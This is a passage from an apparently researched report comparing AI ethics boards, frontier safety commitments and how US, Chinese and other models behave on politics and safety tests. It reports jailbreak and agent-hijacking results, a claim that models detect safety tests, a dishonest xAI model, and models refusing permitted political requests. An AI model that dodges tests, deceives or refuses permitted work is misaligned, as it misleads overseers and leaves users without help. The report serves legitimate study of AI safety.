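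- systems combining humans and machines that strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health;
- algorithms that can mobilise the public or guide social attitudes;
- highly autonomous decision-making systems used where there are risks to safety or health.

The second category shows how a Chinese committee's work can differ from the work of IBM's board, even if their members have similar expertise. A recommendation system that spreads political messages could be an ethical problem in either country, but in China it also concerns the state's control over public opinion. The other two categories would look familiar to an American or European reviewer.

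In August 2025, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published draft measures specifically for AI. Reviewers would check, among other things, whether the choice of training data and the design of an algorithm guard against discrimination. An organisation that could not review a project itself could ask a specialised ethics service centre to do it. This should help small companies, although a centre that depends on fees from developers might be reluctant to reject their projects.

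The 2023 measures require an international research project within their scope to get ethical approval under the rules of each partner's country, so a Chinese company cannot avoid domestic review by pointing to a foreign partner's approval. But the measures govern research and development, and it is less clear whether they would stop a company from selling a finished system to police at home or abroad. IBM's board, by contrast, claims to examine who will use a product and for what.

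### Voluntary and compulsory boards compared

Under China's measures, the government decides some matters that IBM and Google settle for themselves, but each company still appoints its committee's members.

| | IBM's board | Google's internal committees | Committees under China's 2023 measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Leaders of IBM departments | Google managers, social scientists and engineers | Chosen by the organisation; some must come from outside |
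| Power to stop a project | Can refuse it, under the oversight of senior executives | Have refused deals and held back services | Research within the rules needs approval; the most sensitive needs a second review |
| Who learns the result | All IBM employees | Staff, and the public in selected cases | The government, through registration and yearly reports |

On paper, the Chinese committees are more independent of management than IBM's board is, because they include outsiders and a company cannot legally abolish them. But they are less independent of the state, and a committee that answers to the government is unlikely to do much to stop a surveillance system the government wants. IBM's board could in principle refuse a government's request, though the executives above it might not want to lose the contract.

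Rights activists told Reuters that no company's ethics committee can be truly independent, and that competition limits how much a company will disclose. Jascha Galaski of the Civil Liberties Union for Europe thought a transparent and independent committee might be better than any other solution, but unrealistic. Competition also makes it harder for a committee to refuse projects. The American congressman Bill Foster said that companies asked to give up profits for society's sake reply, "What about our shareholders and our competitors?" If a voluntary board rejects a project, the customer may go to a rival. Requiring approval by law reduces this problem within one country, but the customer may still go to a foreign company that doesn't need approval.

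Neither system gives foreigners much information. IBM makes the results of its reviews available to all employees (IBM, 2023), which could help them notice inconsistent decisions, but customers and governments abroad do not see the results. Chinese committees must make their procedures public and report to the authorities each year. A foreign company could therefore learn how a Chinese competitor's committee is supposed to work without finding out whether it has ever rejected anything.

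### What the existence of a board is evidence of

Suppose half of all developers are careful, meaning they would give up a profitable project on ethical grounds. If 90% of the careful developers and 70% of the others have an ethics board, then out of 100 developers, 45 careful ones and 35 others have one. The probability that a developer with a board is careful is therefore 45/80, or 56%. Knowing about the board raises the estimate by only six percentage points, because boards are inexpensive and good for a company's reputation, so most developers who aren't careful have them too.

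If the law requires every developer to have a board, and all of them comply, the estimate stays at 50%. A Chinese company's committee is therefore weaker evidence of the company's values than a voluntary board would be. But if the authorities enforce the rules, it is stronger evidence that the company followed some minimum procedure. The requirement could also make companies more careful over time, if outside members raise objections that managers would not have thought of.

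Turning down valuable business after an ethical review is much better evidence that a developer is careful than publishing principles is. Suppose 50 of 100 developers are careful, and 40% of the careful ones and 10% of the others have turned down business this way. Then 20 of the 25 that did so, or 80%, are careful. These numbers are invented, but they show why Google's decision on credit scoring should count for more than its principles. Still, that decision was evidence only about how Google approached lending in 2020, and would not have helped anyone predict what the company would do about weapons five years later.

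An ethics board is also poor evidence that a company manages the severe risks on which governments come closest to agreeing. IBM's board judges whether a particular use of a system is acceptable, not whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. A developer might refuse every surveillance contract and still release a model it had barely tested. Someone who wants to rely on a foreign company's board would need to know of a project the board refused even though refusing lost the company significant business, preferably in a country where the project was legal, and to hear about it from someone outside the company.

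## Do safety commitments match across companies and countries?

A foreign rival should be able to learn more from a developer's safety commitments than from its ethics board, because the commitments are public and name specific measures. Most frontier developers have signed either the Seoul commitments of May 2024 or the Chinese safety commitments of December 2024. Neither set has an enforcement mechanism, so the companies' conduct since signing matters as much as the commitments themselves.

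### Who signed what

Sixteen companies were on the original Seoul list, which the AI policy database AGORA reproduces with the full text of the commitments in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu, the Beijing company now known as Z.ai. By February 2025, a second Chinese developer, 01.AI, and the American companies Magic and Nvidia had joined, according to MLex (2025).

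Singer's *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025) reports that the organisers had approached other Chinese companies before the summit. Several of China's largest developers signed the domestic version seven months after the summit. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) lists Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, DeepSeek, MiniMax and ByteDance's cloud company among the 17 signatories. Zhipu and 01.AI signed both sets of commitments. Moonshot AI and StepFun, two other leading Chinese developers, are not on the December list.

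### The two texts clause by clause

| Subject | Seoul commitments | Chinese safety commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Assess risks before release and, where appropriate, before and during training; consider outside evaluations | Have experts attack the model to find its faults (red-teaming) before each release or update |
| Thresholds | Define the point at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, explain the choice and give examples | Set "realistic" baselines for safety risks |
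| A model that crosses the threshold | Do not develop or deploy it unless safeguards bring the risk back down | No specific promise |
| Transparency | Publish a safety framework by February 2025 and report on how the company applies it | Disclose safety measures, and tell the public about a model's abilities, limits and risks |
| Security | Protect unreleased model weights (the trained parameters) from hackers and insiders | Protect training data and users' data; test infrastructure for weaknesses |
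| Governance | Assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources | Name a leader responsible for safety and set up a specialised team |
| Open-weight models | No specific promise | Take "appropriate" safety measures |

The signatories of the Chinese and Seoul commitments made similar promises about testing and governance. The Chinese text is more concrete on governance because it calls for a named person in charge of safety at each company. The Chinese signatories also made a commitment on open-weight models, which many of them release, while the Seoul signatories focused on keeping unreleased weights secret.

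The Seoul and Chinese commitments differ mainly in their thresholds. A Seoul signatory that finds its model can help someone make a pathogen has to fix the problem or withhold the model. A Chinese signatory could arguably release such a model if the company had tested it, taken some precautions and told the public about the risk. The Seoul commitments also focus testing on severe risks, whereas the Chinese companies agreed to prioritize testing a model's general reasoning and its reliability in fields such as medicine, finance and law. Such tests are sensible for a product but would not necessarily reveal knowledge about weapons.

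The Seoul commitments let each company choose its own thresholds, so a company could set them too high to matter. They also cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a company slightly behind the leaders could argue that it is exempt. The Chinese commitments, by contrast, apply to AI models in general.

Singer suggests that red lines might have looked too restrictive in China when the government wanted to show it welcomed AI, after a crackdown on technology companies during the pandemic. Singer also thinks the Chinese promises matter more than their wording suggests. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, announced them, and pledges that its industry alliance drew up in 2019 and 2020 later became the basis for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

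### The second Chinese round

In July 2025, CAICT and its partners released a revised text at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), the first five commitments stayed the same in substance. The sixth now includes a promise to prevent the misuse of AI "in high-risk scenarios", but its drafters did not specify the scenarios and removed the earlier references to AI agents and robots. A new seventh commitment is to share risk-management experience with other countries.

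The drafters again left out any promise to withhold a dangerous model. They are very unlikely to have overlooked the subject, since CAICT's own head warned at the same meeting that people could misuse advanced AI to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

Sources disagree about whether DeepSeek signed the second version. Concordia AI reports that five companies (Honor, Sangfor, Vivo, Qi An-Xin and ZTE) joined the original 17, which would bring the total to 22, including DeepSeek. But AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) describes DeepSeek as "conspicuously absent" from the second round. CAICT's announcement, reproduced in Secrss' *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), gives the text of the commitments but no list of signatories. The two accounts could both be right if CAICT copied the original names to its new website without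 asking those companies to sign again. In that case, DeepSeek would still be committed to the first version, but its position on the second would be unknown.

Thirteen Chinese companies have also signed separate safety commitments on AI agents, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

### How companies have kept their promises

American developers made an earlier set of promises to the Biden administration in 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored 16 companies against a detailed rubric for eight commitments, using only what each company had disclosed. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%. The companies did worst on securing model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

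The method probably makes some companies look worse than they are, particularly on security, because publishing details of defences may help a thief. But the promises were also undemanding. In the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments September 2023* (2023), promises that mentioned particular models covered only models more powerful than the best one the company had already produced, so the company could leave its existing products as they were. The scores are now mainly of historical interest, but they are a reason not to assume that companies behave alike because they signed the same text.

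The Seoul commitments offer a simpler test, because signatories promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025. By November 2025, all five American developers in the Future of Life Institute's index had one. The institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) rated two of these frameworks as substantially implemented, based on the companies' own statements, and one as in progress. The institute could not determine how far the other two companies had implemented theirs.

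Mistral and Z.ai also signed the commitments, but neither had published a framework by June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline. AI Frontiers found in October 2025 that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the commitments. Two companies are too few to compare countries, but Mistral is French, so China's political system is unlikely to explain its failure to publish. Alibaba and DeepSeek have not published frameworks either, but they never promised to, since they signed only the Chinese text.

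A company can publish a framework on time and then interpret it generously. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, draws on the work of the Midas Project, a group that tracks changes to such policies, and describes three cases:

- **xAI** published a draft made up largely of placeholders in February 2025 and a proper framework six months late. It promised not to deploy any model that lied more than half the time on a test of honesty called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, on the grounds that the limit did not apply to models for coding.
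- **Google** had promised new evaluations after any material increase in performance. In February 2026 it released an upgrade to Gemini 3 Deep Think that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google first replied that the older model's evaluations still applied, then added that it had carried out further tests.
- **OpenAI** classified GPT-5.3-Codex as highly capable in cybersecurity. In Gallagher's view, this should have triggered safeguards against the model pursuing aims of its own. OpenAI called the wording of its framework ambiguous and argued that these safeguards were only for models that can also act alone for long periods, an ability it has no robust way to measure.

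OpenAI's interpretation of its rule is at least arguable, but xAI's is much weaker, because a coding agent often acts with less supervision than a chatbot, which makes dishonesty more dangerous. In all three cases the company interpreted its own rule, and nobody outside the company could settle whether it was right before the release. A foreign developer that had read these frameworks carefully would still have made wrong predictions about the releases.

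### Frameworks and test results in China

In July 2025, Concordia AI and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published China's first comprehensive framework for severe AI risks. It covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, manipulation, uncontrolled AI research by AI, deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. The two organizations set early-warning indicators and red lines for these dangers and tested 18 advanced models from China and elsewhere against them. AI Frontiers reports that they used testing software from the UK's AI Security Institute.

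This is good evidence that Chinese and Western researchers agree about which dangers to test for and how. It is much weaker evidence about companies, because the framework is voluntary and Shanghai AI Laboratory cannot stop Alibaba or DeepSeek from releasing a model. CAICT has collected 43 practices that companies use to carry out the Chinese commitments, but Concordia AI found the descriptions too generic to reveal much about any one company.

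Leading Chinese AI developers rarely publish safety test results. The California research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine of these developers released between 2021 and September 2026. It found published safety results for only 31 models (3.6%), nine of which had results by launch day, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). It found no safety disclosure at all for 813 models.

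These figures show that a foreign developer usually cannot find out from public sources whether a Chinese model passed a safety test, but they do not prove that the companies broke their commitments. Seven of the nine developers signed the Chinese commitments. They promised to test their models and describe the risks, but did not promise to publish the results, so they may have tested privately. The count also starts more than three years before anyone signed, and it gives a minor update as much weight as a flagship model. SemiAnalysis looked only at Chinese companies, so there is no American percentage to compare with the 3.6%.

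There are signs of change in 2026. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported in September and October on a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, a new safety department at ByteDance, and curbs on the use of Moonshot's Kimi for cyberattacks. CAICT has invited companies to register for a new round of safety assessments (ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*). Concordia AI also counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier safety in April 2026, up from around 36 in June 2025, although the research groups are concentrated in universities (EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026)).

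Visitors to the 2026 World AI Conference came away with the impression that Chinese frontier developers generally treat safety as regulatory compliance. Some people they met argued that American limits on chip exports leave Chinese laboratories with less computing power for testing, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026). That may be true, but it also suits companies that want the limits lifted. If Chinese companies mainly do what regulators require, their voluntary promises are a poor guide to their conduct, and a foreign rival would learn more from the regulations.

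### Nine companies on one scale

The Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index is the broadest attempt to compare developers across borders. The institute gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six areas until 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts graded companies only in the areas they knew best and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the grades to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averaged them.

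| Company | Country | Overall score | Safety frameworks | Information sharing | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.66 | B- | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.28 | C+ | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | United States | 2.01 | C | B- | Yes |
| Meta | United States | 1.32 | C- | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | D- | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | D- | D | No |
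| xAI | United States | 0.65 | D | D | No |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | D- | No |

The American companies average 1.78 and the Chinese companies 0.74, a gap of 1.04. The gap between Anthropic and xAI, both American, is 2.01, almost twice as large. Someone who knew only that a developer was American could therefore badly misjudge its safety practices. The Future of Life Institute likewise calls inadequate safety "a global problem, not a regional one", since the three companies with failing grades come from three continents.

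But nationality is still relevant. If each of the five American companies is paired with each of the three Chinese ones, the American company scores higher in 13 of the 15 pairs, and both exceptions involve xAI. The gap between the best and worst of five companies will also often exceed the gap between two averages, so comparing these gaps cannot by itself show that the country doesn't matter.

The gap varies a great deal by subject. Converting the published letter grades back into numbers gives these approximate averages:

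| Area | American companies | Chinese companies | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 1.8 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| Safety frameworks | 1.9 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Governance and accountability | 1.6 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| Information sharing | 2.2 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Plans for controlling future AI | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Current harms | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.1 |

Chinese companies fall furthest behind where reviewers need company documents, such as test reports. They are nearly level on current harms, which reviewers can judge with less help from the company. This may be because Chinese companies do more safety work than they disclose, or because American companies do more work on future dangers, which wouldn't affect how much harm their current models cause. The index scores fit either explanation.

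The five companies that answered the institute's survey scored highest. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, or the answers may have earned them better grades. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got some credit for signing safety commitments, though one reviewer dismissed the commitments as "generic and used only as a reference". The reviewers thought the two companies' ratings owed more to Chinese regulation than to their own efforts.

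The institute is not neutral either, since it campaigns on the risks of advanced AI and its report calls on companies to keep their promises to pause, regardless of what their competitors do. Six of the seven reviewers work in the United States, Britain or Canada. The seventh is Yi Zeng, who led the drafting of the Beijing AI Principles. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot check whether Zeng judged the Chinese companies differently from the other reviewers.

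### Competitor clauses and the promise to pause

The four highest-scoring companies have all weakened their pledges to pause, which are the promises that should matter most to a foreign rival. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to require a pause if the company could not implement the necessary safeguards. Since version 3.0, of February 2026, Anthropic has promised only to consider pausing, under conditions that include competitors' behaviour. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its requirements in response to what competitors do. The institute's reviewers found that Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, and that Meta had also retreated from its own.

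These changes differ. OpenAI can relax a safeguard, whereas Anthropic has made a whole pause conditional. The reviewers mainly criticized Google DeepMind and Meta for withdrawing promises to pause. But one reviewer saw the same weakness in all the developers' frameworks: "strict application is not required when competitors do not apply similar practices".

Competitor clauses are hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, which all four companies signed. In the extreme case, signatories "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all", with no exception for what rivals do. The companies can point to another passage that lets them change their approaches if they explain the changes publicly. That passage seems to be about how a company keeps risks below its thresholds, not whether it has to, but no one has the authority to rule on this.

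Anthropic has given the fullest defence. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company could not make promises on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead". The argument is that if the most careful developer stops, less careful ones will build the same systems anyway. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, also argued that forcing a company to slow down whenever its model crosses a threshold creates "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure.

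Karnofsky's argument deserves to be taken seriously, especially from the point of view of a foreign developer, who is better off with an honest report that a rival's model is dangerous than with a false all-clear from a company that wants to avoid a pause. But the argument works only if dropping the pause leads the company to report more candidly. It also supports outside testing at least as strongly as it supports dropping the pause.

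Critics object that a safety commitment is worth little if a company drops it when it becomes hard to keep. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate limits on returns. The institute's reviewers think that conditional promises encourage a race to the bottom, and that Anthropic's retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board". Gallagher adds that Anthropic wrote a separate, much less detailed framework to comply with California's safety law, which left its fuller policy without legal force.

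Gallagher nevertheless accepts much of Anthropic's diagnosis, arguing that the old policy failed because it applied to Anthropic alone. Gallagher proposes that an independent body write minimum standards for every company, as one does for accountants. This is more realistic than the reviewers' demand that each company promise to stop unilaterally, since four companies have already made such promises and backed away from them. But American standards would not bind Z.ai or Alibaba in China, so a developer in California could still point to competitors there.

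Suppose a developer with a competitor clause will keep an expensive safeguard only if all its close rivals have a similar one. It has three rivals in its own country and is 90% confident about each. If these judgements are independent, the probability that all three have the safeguard is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73.

Adding a foreign rival that publishes no test results, and that the developer gives a 50% chance of having the safeguard, lowers the probability to 0.36. The developer could then drop the safeguard just because the rival published no results, even if the rival had tested its model thoroughly and put the safeguard in place.

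If other developers have similar clauses, one company's decision to relax a safeguard because of a mistaken belief about a rival can give them a reason to relax theirs too. A clause does less harm if the company must first confirm that a rival lacks the safeguard and then announce the change, because the rival can then correct the mistake. The Chinese commitments contain no competitor clause, but the companies don't need one because they haven't promised to withhold dangerous models.

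## Do models from different countries behave alike?

Outsiders can test a developer's finished models even if the developer publishes no test results. Researchers have asked models from the United States, China, Europe and Russia the same questions to compare their values and safety. A model's values are the political and moral leanings of its answers, such as how it describes leaders and which political requests it refuses. Its safety depends on whether it helps people cause serious harm and whether it stays under its operator's control. Two models can match on one and differ on the other, so whether a model praises or freely criticises the Chinese Communist Party doesn't show whether it will refuse to help with a pathogen.

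### How models describe political figures

*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024) is the broadest comparison of values, covering 19 models from eight countries. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues asked each model to describe 3,991 politically relevant people, using whichever of the UN's six official languages it supported. They then showed each description to the same model in a new conversation and asked it to rate the writer's probable opinion of the person on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. They avoided asking for opinions directly because small changes in wording can change a model's answers to such questions.

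The researchers also tagged each person with political positions, such as support for human rights or for the European Union, and compared the average ratings for each tag. A scale running from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism accounted for 54.7% of the variation. A second scale, with criticism of China at one end, accounted for 11.3%. Both the developer's region and the language of the prompt affected the ratings. The contrast was strongest between American models answering in English and Chinese models answering in Chinese. The people the American models rated much more favourably were mostly Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while those the Chinese models preferred were mostly Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

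Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini favoured people with progressive views, while xAI's Grok was more favourable to those who stressed national sovereignty. The models from Anthropic and OpenAI were closer to Grok than to Gemini. In China, Alibaba's Qwen seemed to suit an international audience and Baidu's model a domestic one. Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers, said the effects "may be relatively small when considered in isolation" (Dolan, 2026, *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*). The method could understate them, because a model that treats its own slant as normal may rate a slanted description as neutral.

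Researchers can also compare models' answers with those people give in surveys of values. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023), Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic asked one of the company's models questions from Pew and the World Values Survey. By default, its answers most resembled those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. Translating the questions into another language did not reliably bring its answers closer to the views of that language's speakers. The study covered only one American model, so it cannot show whether a Chinese model's answers would be closer to Chinese opinion.

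### What models refuse to discuss

Refusals are easier to measure than slant. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each, in 2023 and 2025. Many were about events or people that the Chinese government has censored. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM, from the company now called Z.ai, 10%. None of the five models from outside China refused more than 2.8% of the time.

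Like refusals, inaccurate answers can hide information. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the models from outside China. Two other Chinese models, BaiChuan and ChatGLM, were within that range at about 8%.

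Like Chinese models, some Russian models avoid domestic politics. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that two of them, GigaChat and YandexGPT, refused very often when asked in Russian about political figures. But the French model Mistral and the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek all refused most often in Arabic, which censorship in France or China does not explain. The study also counted as refusals some answers in which a model said it did not know the person.

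American models look less distinctive when asked to write political criticism. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about online content, tested ten American and Chinese models, including one of Meta's, in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). The researchers asked the models for protest flyers and satirical limericks about the leaders and governments of ten countries. Five punish such criticism (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), and five do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). On average, the models refused 34% of requests about the first group and 14% about the second. The table gives results for seven of the models.

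| Model | Developer's country | Refusals, countries that permit criticism | Refusals, countries that punish it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | United States | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | China | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | United States | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | United States | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | United States | 23% | 24% |
| Grok 4 Fast | United States | 0% | 0% |

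The two DeepSeek models are in the middle of this table, and an American model, Claude Sonnet 4, has the largest gap. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* that it refused every request for a flyer criticising Xi Jinping and produced every one criticising Donald Trump. It also refused 47.5% of requests about Taiwan, compared with 7.5% for the other four countries that permit criticism. The Taiwan requests were for criticism of Taiwan's own authorities, so the refusals look more like avoidance of a sensitive subject than support for Beijing.

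These results do not contradict Pan and Xu's, because the tasks were different. A Chinese model can be unusual in refusing to explain who a Chinese dissident was but typical in refusing to write a flyer against the king of Thailand. The American models often justified their refusals by citing foreign laws or the danger to protesters, although the requests came from Australia. The Oversight Board could not determine the cause of the refusals, and warns that a model's explanation for refusing is not reliable.

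### Where the differences come from

Developers first train a model to predict text from a very large collection, a stage called pre-training. In post-training, they shape its behaviour with example answers and people's ratings of its responses. Political leanings can enter at either stage, and the law can affect both.

Waight, Yang and colleagues, in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, searched CulturaX, a public collection of text that developers use for training, and found 3.1 million Chinese-language documents that matched material the Chinese state had scripted or coordinated. That is only 1.64% of the Chinese documents, but the share rose as high as 24% among those that mentioned political leaders or institutions. They then gave Meta's Llama 2 extra training on 6,400 state-scripted articles. When asked about Chinese politics in Chinese, the retrained model gave the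 more pro-government answer nearly 80% of the time.

The researchers could not retrain the commercial models, so they asked them the same questions in Chinese and in English. In 75.3% of comparisons, human raters who did not know which answer was which judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China's leaders and institutions. In a wider test of 37 countries, models also gave more favourable answers about governments with little press freedom when asked in the local language. That result is only a correlation, but together with the Llama experiment it is good evidence that a government can influence foreign models by controlling its own media, even without any contact with the models' developers.

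Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, trace national preferences to post-training instead. They compared seven models before and after that stage, using short stories about disputes between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft. The model had to choose which country acted more justifiably, and the researchers swapped the countries' roles to cancel out any effect of the order. They measured its preference in log-odds:

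log P(A) − log P(B)

Here P(A) is the probability that the model picks country A. A score of 0 is neutral, and a score of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in favour of A. Before post-training, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15 for China, not significantly different from neutral. Afterwards it scored 2.91, or odds of about 18 to 1. Post-training moved all three Western models against China and three of the four Chinese models towards it. The exception was Yi, from the Beijing company 01.AI.

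Qwen's shift is large and hard to explain by its training text, but the general pattern rests on seven small models. Of the four Chinese models, only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China. Bladon and Bent accept that a model may pick up preferences in pre-training that a multiple-choice test does not reveal. This could explain why their results differ from those of Waight and colleagues, who used open-ended questions. The experiment also does not isolate the effect of human feedback, because post-training includes example answers that the developer chooses.

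Legal rules are a third possible cause, since China requires developers to restrict political content. Pan and Xu point out that the gap between Chinese and foreign models was smaller on 30 less sensitive topics. If the gap came only from worse technology or different customers, Chinese models should have done badly on those topics too. ChatGLM, which had the lowest refusal rate of the Chinese models, was also the only one released before China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. That fits the legal explanation, but it is only one model, and Pan and Xu do not claim to have shown that the law caused the refusals.

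They also found that all the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was smaller than the one between Chinese and foreign models. However, outright refusals may be a poor measure of the effect of language, because they don't include deflections, such as sending the user to official channels. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found that deflections made up 23% of models' answers to political requests in Chinese and 2% in English.

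The evidence of a language effect is strongest for questions about governments that control their media. On other subjects, the effect is less consistent. Five of Bladon and Bent's seven models became more favourable to China when the prompt was in Chinese, but this could easily be chance. The French model Mistral's score on France rose from −1.46 to 0.45 when the prompt changed from English to French, but the English score is unreliable because the model put only 9% of its probability on either permitted answer. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that earlier studies disagree, and that at least one found that a model's political opinions mostly carry over from one language to another.

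Messing, one of Waight's co-authors, reran the main tests on current models and found that all of them still produced more favourable descriptions of China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. DeepSeek V4 Pro's descriptions were the most favourable in both languages, so prompting a Chinese model in English does not make it equivalent to an American one.

### Safety tests by governments and independent groups

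Safety testers usually have a stake in the result. The main US government tester, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department, which also restricts chip exports to China. In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models. When testers used a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards), DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models. AI agents built on R1-0528 were also, on average, 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had planted in the material they were working with.

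A Chinese model did better the following year. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports mixed results:

- **Cyberattacks:** GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, even with a public jailbreak. But it never refused in ten tasks that involved turning a known software flaw into a working attack, without any stated malicious purpose.
- **Biology:** It answered fewer sensitive questions than other Chinese models, but many more than the American models did.
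- **Hijacking:** No publicly available attack took control of an agent built on it. It also withstood attacks tailored to each model better than other open-weight models, though less well than closed American ones.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 by downloading it and running it on its own servers, but tested the American models as the public receives them, including any separate filters the developer adds. This is a sensible way to find out what help a malicious user could get, because anyone can download GLM-5.2. But it is a less fair comparison of the companies' efforts, because it excludes any filters Z.ai has on its own service.

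Neither evaluation supports treating Chinese models as a single group. Neo Research, a small safety laboratory in Singapore, found that a three-year-old jailbreak still worked on DeepSeek V4 Pro but failed against Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Max and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. American models are not secure either. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the British government's AI Security Institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested. But the effort required varies, and for some types of request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one model as another released six months earlier.

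CAICT, the Chinese think tank that organised the domestic safety commitments, has also criticised Chinese models. In 2025, it tested 15 open-source coding models: nine from Alibaba, four from Z.ai and two from DeepSeek. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as controllable. People without expert skills obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and the models rejected fewer than 40% of advanced prompt attacks, according to Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China.

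CAICT answers to a ministry that promotes China's technology industry, and it relies on an industry alliance to get companies to take part. Its unflattering findings are more believable because these ties gave it little reason to exaggerate the problem. But it reports most of its results anonymously, as ChinAI notes, so a foreign buyer often cannot tell which model failed. It also tested only Chinese models in this round, so its figures don't show whether American ones would have done better.

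CAICT and CAISI agree that Chinese models can give real help with cyberattacks. They differ more on what else a safety test should cover. CAICT observes that foreign tests emphasise severe risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests focus on whether a model complies with domestic law, policy and values. When it examined DeepSeek's R1 with the Chinese company Ant Group, CAICT reported that 6% of the model's reasoning touched on sensitive categories and called this a new kind of content security risk. An American tester might not count such content as a safety failure.

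The gap may be narrowing. In February 2026, CAICT added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its benchmark, but the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new list, according to Concordia AI. The first results covered AI agents that run on devices such as phones. These agents rarely produced harmful text, but many did not reliably refuse harmful tasks, so a chatbot test alone would have made them look safer than they were.

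Concordia AI runs a monitoring platform that applies the same tests to models from leading developers around the world, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The tests cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control. In May 2026, Concordia reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold, according to headlines in AI Safety in China. Concordia had launched a new version of the platform before the August report, so changes to the tests may explain some of the rise. Overall risk can also rise despite better safeguards if models' capabilities grow faster than the safeguards improve.

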